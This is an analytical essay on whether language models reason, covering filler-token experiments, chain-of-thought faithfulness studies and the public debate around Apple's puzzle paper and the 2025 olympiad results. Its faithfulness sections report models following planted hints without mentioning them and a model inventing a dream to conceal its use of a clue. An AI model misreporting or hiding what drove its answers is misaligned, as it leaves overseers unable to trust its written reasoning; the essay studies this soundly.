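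A very small network did badly on long lists when it had to answer at once, but could solve them perfectly after a row of dots. Each dot gives the network another position, where it can add a different pair of entries. Later layers can then check whether a third entry completes any of the pairs. The network learned to do this only when its training also included written solutions made of independent sums, rather than solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Ordinary models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from dots.

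Newer models do gain from filler, as Greenblatt found with the numbers from 1 to 300. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report the same for two open-weight models. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Access to the weights also let the researchers examine hidden states. When DeepSeek V3 used dots, the intermediate values were spread over the dots and appeared in the same order of layers as when it answered immediately. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the point where the model wrote it.

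Brauer and colleagues then copied the internal states at the dots from one problem into another. The answer changed in 34.7% of cases, though it became the other problem's answer in only 6.4%. The answer therefore depends on something in these states, even though a reader learns nothing from the dots.

So better scores with a chain of thought don't prove that the model used the words. But dots can't store a result for the network to build on, as a written "Texas" can. According to Pfau and colleagues, a transformer with dots can still solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve however long the input is, while a long enough chain of thought can go beyond that class.

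If intermediate steps help because they store results, most of the English around those results should be unnecessary. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes an experiment in which removing everything except numbers and symbols from written solutions to tasks such as long multiplication hardly changed accuracy.

### Removing half the steps

Ordinary chains of thought also contain steps that seem to do little. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tried to measure how much each one matters. They cut the text off right after a step, made the model answer, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had originally reached. Then they slightly changed the numbers in that step and measured again. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with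 the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average of the two effects:

score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose that changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. The model could reach the answer without this step if the earlier ones are intact, but the step can lead it to the answer when they are faulty.

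Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps from a finished solution barely affected the answers, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly made them worse.

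I think these percentages overstate how much of the text has no effect on the answer. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the tester demands an answer after the second. The model may assign the right answer a very low probability whether or not the second step is intact, so the step scores near zero. But if the model had continued, an error in that step could have made the other eight wrong. This would also help explain why later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "greedy" and may miss some causal routes. Deleting steps from a finished solution has a similar weakness, because a model may need a step to write the rest of the solution but not to give the answer once the rest is written.

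The paper's training experiment is better evidence. A model trained on solutions with the low-scoring half removed wrote 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is about 33%.) So about a third of the text was unnecessary, at least for that model on those problems.

They also found cases where a model wrote a correct check of faulty working but still gave the wrong answer. Adding a certain vector to the hidden states at the check made the model follow the check in up to about 51% of these cases. The text was the same either way, so reading it wouldn't have shown whether the model was using the check.

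### Planted hints

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a note that a professor thinks the answer is B, and look at the cases where the model switches to B. If the written reasoning never mentions the professor, it has left out something that influenced the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. An earlier study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because three automatic ways of judging the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

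Users often see only the final answer, which mentions hints much less often than the thinking text does. A keyword search found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking texts but only 28.6% of final answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint and found that 11.8% had no acknowledgment in either text.

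Training may do little to make the steps more faithful. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful steps. Yet people often treat the steps as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought present them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

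However, an unmentioned hint doesn't show that the written steps played no part in the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives the example of a model asked whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. The model first wrote that the coin would sink and answered no. After a hint attributed to a professor, it wrote that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along and answered yes. The hint may have changed the steps, which then changed the answer. If so, the text includes the reasoning that led to the answer but omits why the model reasoned that way. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, says that one of the most cited early papers on the subject essentially tests and rejects a naive picture in which the question leads to the steps and the steps lead to the answer. Even if that picture is wrong, the steps could still be one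 cause among several.

A professor's hint is also very easy to use, since a model can take in "the answer is B" in a single forward pass without needing to write about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested hints that take work to use. METR chose math questions that a model had failed ten times out of ten, then added clues to the answers. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

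METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't work out without writing out steps. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. The models often didn't say that they were using a clue, but they showed their working. In METR's illustration, a model claims it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model made up the dream, but it did use the arithmetic it wrote down to reach the answer.

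This is the best evidence that steps matter more when a model can't reach the answer without them. But METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on clues, and the models date from 2025. As models get better at solving problems in one pass, with or without filler, they will need to write down their steps for fewer problems.

### Steps in vectors instead of words

Some models take intermediate steps that nobody can read. In COCONUT (short for "chain of continuous thought"), the program feeds the last layer's hidden state, a vector, back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. The vector could in principle keep several possibilities that choosing a single word would eliminate.

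In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers depend on these vectors. They trained four fairly small models to use either written steps or five vectors, then swapped the steps or vectors between exam questions. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.3% when it was given another question's written steps, but only from 71.3% to 69.9% when it was given another question's vectors, which changed 11.4% of its answers. The other models showed the same contrast.

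The team also changed multiple-choice questions so that certain options were correct more often, and preceded open questions with passages full of material that was related to the answer but didn't state it. The models with vectors relied heavily on these shortcuts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders and that COCONUT is "a pseudo-reasoning mechanism".

This swap doesn't support such a general conclusion. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and Pan and colleagues cite research showing that written steps make little difference there and help mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. If a model can answer without steps, we shouldn't expect it to depend on the vectors. A fairer test would swap the vectors on problems that the model can solve only with them.

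The result for written steps is more surprising, because irrelevant text led these models to wrong answers, while the Arizona State model solved mazes after writing irrelevant traces. Training probably explains the difference. The maze model had learned from mismatched traces, whereas these models normally wrote steps about the question they were answering and had not been trained to ignore those steps.

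### Should anyone call them thoughts?

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory ran the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that calling the tokens thoughts is wishful, has little evidence behind it, creates false confidence and may send researchers in fruitless directions. One of their studies directly supports the point about confidence. People who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

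They limit their claim to what the tokens mean to a user, and don't object to studying how the tokens help the model. They suggest that the tokens act as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct solution more likely, whether or not a person can understand it. Kambhampati compares this to mumbling words to jog your memory, which fits his view that models perform approximate retrieval. But "Texas" is also an addition to the prompt that makes "Austin" more likely, and it does so because it is the intermediate result. So the suggestion doesn't exclude step-by-step inference.

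When a person says "aha", she may be reporting a sudden change in her mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state, because its next pass differs only by one extra token. This argument is also hasty, because the pass that produced "aha" had its own hidden states, and an experimenter could check whether they had changed abruptly.

*State over Tokens* (2025) agrees that we shouldn't read the tokens as English, but argues that they carry the state of the computation from one forward pass to the next, since each pass starts afresh from the text. Similarly, when a pupil doing addition writes a small 1 above the tens column, she would go wrong without it, but it doesn't describe what happened in her brain. A scratchpad can help a model reach an answer without accurately reporting how the model reached it. Evidence of unfaithfulness therefore doesn't show that a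 model isn't reasoning.

People's reports of their own reasoning are unreliable too. Kambhampati and colleagues, citing the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), note that explanations after the fact may reveal little about how someone reached a conclusion. We don't conclude from this that people never reason, but it doesn't give us a reason to trust a model's explanations either.

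### What a trace can establish

Under the behavioral criterion, whether faulty intermediate steps count against a model depends on what we asked for. If we asked for a path through a maze, a nonsensical trace doesn't count against the model, so the one trained on mismatched traces passes as well as the one trained on matching traces. If we asked for a proof, the steps are the answer, so an invalid step makes it wrong.

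The algorithmic criterion requires that the steps produce the answer, which a valid trace alone can't show. We can test this by editing a step. Suppose a model writes "Texas" as a step before answering "Austin". If we change "Texas" to "Georgia" and the model answers "Atlanta", the answer depends on that step as it would in a two-step procedure. This is an interchange intervention that needs no access to the network's internals. It tests the system made up of the network and the text it writes to itself, in which the text is an internal state. If the model still answers "Austin", it may have found the capital some other way or noticed that the edited step is false, so testers should also use invented facts.

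For the mechanistic criterion, we also need to know how the network reads one step and writes the next. Pan and colleagues provide some evidence of this, describing attention heads that retrieve earlier written results, such as one that attends to "Step 4" to write "Step 5". But the written steps don't show the computation between them. In METR's example, a model could write that the phrase has 54 characters and then that the answer is 4,056. The text would show that it added 54 and 4,002, but not whether it did so by carrying digits, turning dials or combining a few hundred heuristics.

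## Which criterion does each side of the public dispute assume?

Few people who argue in public about whether language models reason define the word, but we can often infer their definition from what they accept as proof. A high score may be enough for someone who holds the behavioral criterion, while someone who holds the algorithmic one will ask how the model got it. Matching people to criteria this way is an interpretation, and some of them might object.

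### Apple's researchers and their critics

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". This could be a purely behavioral claim that the models solve small puzzles and fail large ones. But one of the lead researchers, Iman Mirzadeh, went further and applied the algorithmic criterion in a message to Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and longtime critic of neural networks. Marcus reports in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that Mirzadeh wrote that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent".

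The team acknowledges that it mostly had no access to the models' internal states, so it inferred the process from answers and written traces. If a model did much better once its prompt included the solving procedure, that would presumably count against the team's view.

Lawsen ended his reply by asking whether tests can "distinguish reasoning from typing". He meant the paper as satire, according to Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, though some of its objections were sound. His argument also assumes the algorithmic criterion, but he accepts a correct program as proof that the model has the procedure, while Apple's team wants the model to carry out the procedure itself. A model that could program only famous puzzles would be evidence against his argument.

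In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, Lawrence Chan (2025) rejects the assumption that a system either reasons or doesn't. When he repeated the Tower of Hanoi test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, for puzzles with nine or more disks, that the full list of moves would take too many tokens. It gave the correct algorithm, then wrote out a wrong list anyway. Chan regards this as evidence of good judgment, which seems generous given the wrong list. He says that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would use a program.

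Chan thinks any reasoner with limited resources relies on heuristics, and that what matters is how well those heuristics "generalize to domains of interest". This behavioral criterion is a matter of degree. Unusually, he also says what might persuade him that language models have a fundamental limit, such as reliability that stops improving far below the human level, or models that continue to be easily distracted by irrelevant details.

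### People who care about results

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that with language models it is "more productive to talk about what they can do". He had taken the same approach in July 2025, when an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that "a next-word prediction machine" had produced "genuinely creative proofs". Bubeck judges the model by its proofs and does not count the way it works against it.

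But Bubeck sometimes makes claims about process as well as results. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the model that solved the unit distance problem had used outside tools, he said that it "is reasoning like a human would", which a correct proof can't establish. Failures by the newest models on Apple's puzzles would count against his claims about their abilities. But to challenge the comparison with humans, someone would have to show that the proof didn't depend on the model's intermediate steps.

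In its announcement of the olympiad result, reposted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI calls the system an "experimental reasoning LLM". The company measures progress in reasoning by how long the best humans take to solve the problems, from about 0.1 minutes for grade-school problems to about 100 minutes for olympiad ones. This is a behavioral measure because it describes which problems a model can solve, not how it solves them.

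Google researchers had been more cautious when they introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. The written steps resembled human thought, but the researchers didn't take this as proof of reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* quotes them as leaving open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

Willison cares "only about whether" language models "have useful applications today", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025). Usefulness isn't a criterion for reasoning, and someone who wants to use a model may not need one.

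### People who want the right procedure

Subbarao Kambhampati's remark that models "probably are not learning the algorithm" would be irrelevant under the behavioral criterion. He doesn't think this makes the models useless, and in a message that Marcus quotes, he says that failing to learn any single algorithm reliably is "not a complete deal killer". If models did equally well on problems with many similar training examples and on problems with few, that would be evidence against his hypothesis of approximate retrieval.

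Tal Linzen's requirement is algorithmic. He wants a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus quotes Linzen on a language task that models could do with small grammars and short strings, though their accuracy dropped quickly as the problems grew. Accuracy that held up on larger problems would go some way toward meeting Linzen's requirement.

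Melanie Mitchell also sets an algorithmic requirement, "the right answer for the right reason". She explains in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* that someone who can reason about addition can solve any addition problem, not only 23 + 37. She would therefore count systematic success on altered problems as evidence of reasoning.

But "the right reason" could mean either a reason that works in every case or the reason a person would have. A model might reliably solve a visual puzzle using a rule that no person would think of. Mitchell's argument about trust supports only the first meaning, because we can trust a strange rule if it always works.

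### Marcus and Chollet

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. In a 1999 experiment, he found that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time could not. His standard is behavioral, and the suitable test is performance on unfamiliar problems.

He also demands reliability. He accepts that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but says we invented computers to do such tasks better than people. He doesn't want artificial general intelligence (AGI) that forgets to "carry the one" just because humans sometimes do. This standard is still behavioral, but much stricter than matching human performance.

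When critics pointed out that models can solve the puzzles by writing code, Marcus shifted toward the algorithmic criterion, asking whether the models "conceptually understand Hanoi". A model could satisfy one of his demands and fail another, just as a calculator is reliable without understanding arithmetic and a mathematics teacher who understands it sometimes makes mistakes. If a model reliably solved unfamiliar problems without code, it would meet his first two demands, but he could still ask whether it understood them.

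François Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, not by its skill at a task. A commenter on Chan's essay attributes to Chollet the view that AGI will have arrived when people can hardly design tests on which humans do much better than machines. That standard is behavioral, but a score on a single test is not enough to show intelligence as he defines it.

In the table, the last column is mostly inference, since few of these people have said what would change their minds.

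| Speaker | Claim | Criterion assumed | Evidence that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Models lack "generalizable reasoning capabilities" | Algorithmic | Models that carry out a supplied procedure on large puzzles |
| Lawsen | The tests confused reasoning with "typing" | Algorithmic | Models that can write programs only for familiar puzzles |
| Chan | What matters is how well heuristics generalize | Behavioral, by degree | Reliability that levels off far below people's |
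| Bubeck | It is "more productive to talk about what they can do" | Behavioral, but algorithmic when he says "like a human" | New models that fail Apple's puzzles, or proofs that don't depend on the steps |
| OpenAI's announcement | A "reasoning LLM" solved problems that take people 100 minutes | Behavioral | Failure on new problems of similar difficulty |
| Kambhampati | Models "probably are not learning the algorithm" | Algorithmic | Equal success with many or few similar training examples |
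| Linzen | A system should "apply an algorithm reliably" | Algorithmic, whatever the name | For doubts about current models, accuracy that holds up as problems grow |
| Mitchell | We want "the right answer for the right reason" | Algorithmic | For her doubts about models, systematic success on altered problems |
| Marcus | Networks break down outside their training data | Behavioral, but algorithmic when he asks about understanding | Reliable success on unfamiliar problems without code |
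| Chollet | Skill alone doesn't show intelligence | Behavioral, plus efficient learning | For doubts about a system's intelligence, learning new tasks as efficiently as people |

Nobody in the table clearly holds the mechanistic criterion. Several make claims about what happens inside the models, but none says that experimenters must examine a model's internals before we can call what it does "reasoning".

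### A medal and a puzzle

Suppose an optimist says that models reason, because one of them won an olympiad gold medal, and a skeptic replies that they don't, because models can't solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

The medal was a real achievement. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the olympiad's president, who confirmed Google's score and said the graders found most of its proofs easy to follow.

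The puzzle results were real too, but they came from other models. The olympiad systems were experimental, while Apple tested models that were already available, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So neither side has shown that the medal-winning model would fail the puzzles or that the models Apple tested could write olympiad proofs.

Even if one model did both, the two results wouldn't conflict. The standard proof that the Tower of Hanoi has a solution for any number of disks is short. If we can move n − 1 disks, we can also move n, by moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to its destination, and then moving the others on top of it. We can move one disk, so the method works for any number. A mathematician could write this proof in a minute and then lose her place at move 40 of the 255 moves for eight disks, and the optimist would point to her proof while the skeptic pointed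 to her mistake.

Under the behavioral criterion, the medal and the puzzle both count as evidence, and the two sides disagree about what range of problems the criterion should cover. The optimist cares about problems that require insight, while the skeptic also includes long, routine procedures. Neither result shows which range to choose.

Under the algorithmic criterion, the medal is only indirect evidence. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus calls the scores impressive but says their importance is hard to judge because the companies reveal so little about how the systems work. He also knew little about how the models in Apple's tests worked. A failure can show that a system is unreliable even if we don't know how it works, but it doesn't by itself show that the system can't reason, because systems that reason can also fail.

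Each side needs to explain the other's evidence. Chan explains the puzzle failures by saying that models give up on long lists. In that case, asking for a few moves at a time should help a lot, but when researchers tried this, Gemini 2.5 Pro still struggled at around eight disks. Kambhampati explains the success in mathematics by saying that models have absorbed many examples of written steps in a field where a checker can verify the result. If so, they should do worse in fields where examples are scarce and answers are hard to check.

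### Have the skeptics moved the goalposts?

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, describes a pattern in which people say language models can never do something and the next version soon does it. It cites much of Marcus's writing as an example.

It is fair to accuse skeptics of changing their criterion if they named a behavioral one, saw a model meet it, and then asked for something else without admitting it. Marcus has made claims that rest on behavioral criteria. Before GPT-4 came out, he offered to bet that it would still make reasoning mistakes. In 2025, he called it embarrassing that models couldn't reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi. If a model reliably solves it, he should give up that argument.

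But Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* interprets Marcus as believing that even a model with enough training data to answer every reasoning question would be "something like a giant lookup table". Someone who believes this has no behavioral criterion to change when a model scores higher. He should say so from the start, though, or his examples of failure will suggest that success would change his mind.

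A skeptic can also have a good reason to abandon a test. According to Quanta Magazine, it was hard to imagine in the 1990s that brute-force search could beat the world chess champion. Someone who had taken championship chess as evidence of humanlike thought learned that a machine could win without it. She could then stop treating chess as evidence without changing her criterion.

Such changes are easier to trust when people announce their standards early. Before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that even a gold medal for AlphaProof, Google's theorem-proving system, might reveal nothing if none of the problems needed much creativity. It said that creative problem-solving would be the most interesting result. After the contest, Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder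 than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder. Because Epoch AI had explained its standard beforehand, this argument looks less like an excuse for dismissing the medals.

Marcus's claim about training data has been more consistent than his critics suggest. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he still calls generalization beyond the training data the core challenge, while granting that networks do it somewhat better than in 1998. It is hard to tell whether a model meets this standard while companies keep their training data secret. Marcus could help by naming some unfamiliar problems before a model attempts them.

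Marcus also counts success with code as a victory for his view that AI should combine neural networks with symbols. The olympiad results are harder to count as support for that view. The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* reports that the models used no symbolic tools while solving the problems, though such tools may have helped in training.

Optimists can change their standards after a failure too. Marcus accuses some of promising AGI that will transform the world and then asking for credit because humans also make mistakes. Optimists could also dismiss every failure by blaming an obsolete model. Bubeck replied to Apple's results that way, but anyone with access to newer models can check whether the problem remains.

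### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after mental abilities. In a passage quoted by Quanta Magazine, he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He said the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. McDermott called the misleading names "wishful mnemonics".

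We can try this with "reasoning model". Let G0034 be a language model that developers have trained to write a long text before it answers. "G0034 solves harder mathematics problems than models that answer at once" is still an informative, testable claim. "G0034 reasons" clearly needs an argument, while "a reasoning model reasons" can sound true by definition. Højer similarly complains that in research on language models, "reasoning" has come to describe the format of a model's output instead of a logical process.

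McDermott argues that a name isn't evidence. That doesn't make the name wrong, and his phrase "until proven innocent" allows for proof. In the Dallas experiment, swapping the "Texas" features for the "Georgia" ones would have changed the answer to "Atlanta" even if the researchers had called the features G0035 and G0036. The experiment therefore gives us a reason to use the labels.

The warning also applies to the skeptics' terms. Calling a process "approximate retrieval" doesn't show that the model retrieves anything, and calling its steps "mumblings" doesn't show that their meaning is irrelevant. Kambhampati seems to accept this. He told the magazine that "a fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory," and he presents approximate retrieval as a working hypothesis.

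The Quanta Magazine essay compares "reasoning" to "horsepower", a word we can use for a car without believing that it contains a horse. But horsepower is a unit with an agreed definition, which "reasoning" lacks. A customer may well expect a reasoning model to handle problems unlike any in its training data, and whether it can is part of the dispute.

### Is the dispute merely verbal?

A simple way to find out is to ban the word "reason" and see what people still disagree about.

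Some disagreements disappear once "generalizable reasoning" is defined. Chan concedes that no language model of the time could write out every move for fifteen disks in the format Apple asked for, and Apple's team doesn't deny that models can write a program that prints those moves. If the term means carrying out a long procedure by hand, both Chan and the models lacked it. Chan has it, and the models showed at least part of it, if it means recognizing that a program would work better and writing one.

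Much of the argument over AGI is similar. Marcus wants a system that combines human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, while Chan is interested in the flexible intelligence that people already have. A model could achieve one of these goals without the other, so giving each its own name would reduce their disagreement.

Whether to count tools is also partly a question about words. Marcus and Chan agree that a model with a code interpreter can solve puzzles the model can't solve alone. They can describe the two systems separately without deciding which one to call a reasoner. They might still disagree about how reliably the combined system would use a program when a puzzle requires one.

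Kambhampati and Bubeck also disagree about how a model's answer depends on its training data and on the intermediate steps. Researchers can test their claims whether or not we call the process reasoning.

People also disagree about whether today's limits will last. Marcus thinks language models are not a direct route to the kind of AGI that would transform society for the better. Chan replies that many past failures disappeared as models grew and researchers worked on them, so a critic has to explain why the remaining ones won't. We can't settle this disagreement by defining reasoning.

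Mitchell and Willison also disagree about values. Mitchell wants to trust these systems even where nobody can check their answers, while Willison wants to know what they are good for now. They could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about how much its errors matter.

The clearest remaining disagreement is about unfamiliar problems. Marcus expects performance to break down there, while someone who thinks models have learned general procedures expects it to hold up much better. Both sides could agree on a puzzle with newly invented rules and predict a particular model's accuracy at each puzzle size. The test can then show whose prediction was closer, unless the predictions are the same, in which case the two sides may be arguing only about the word "reasoning".
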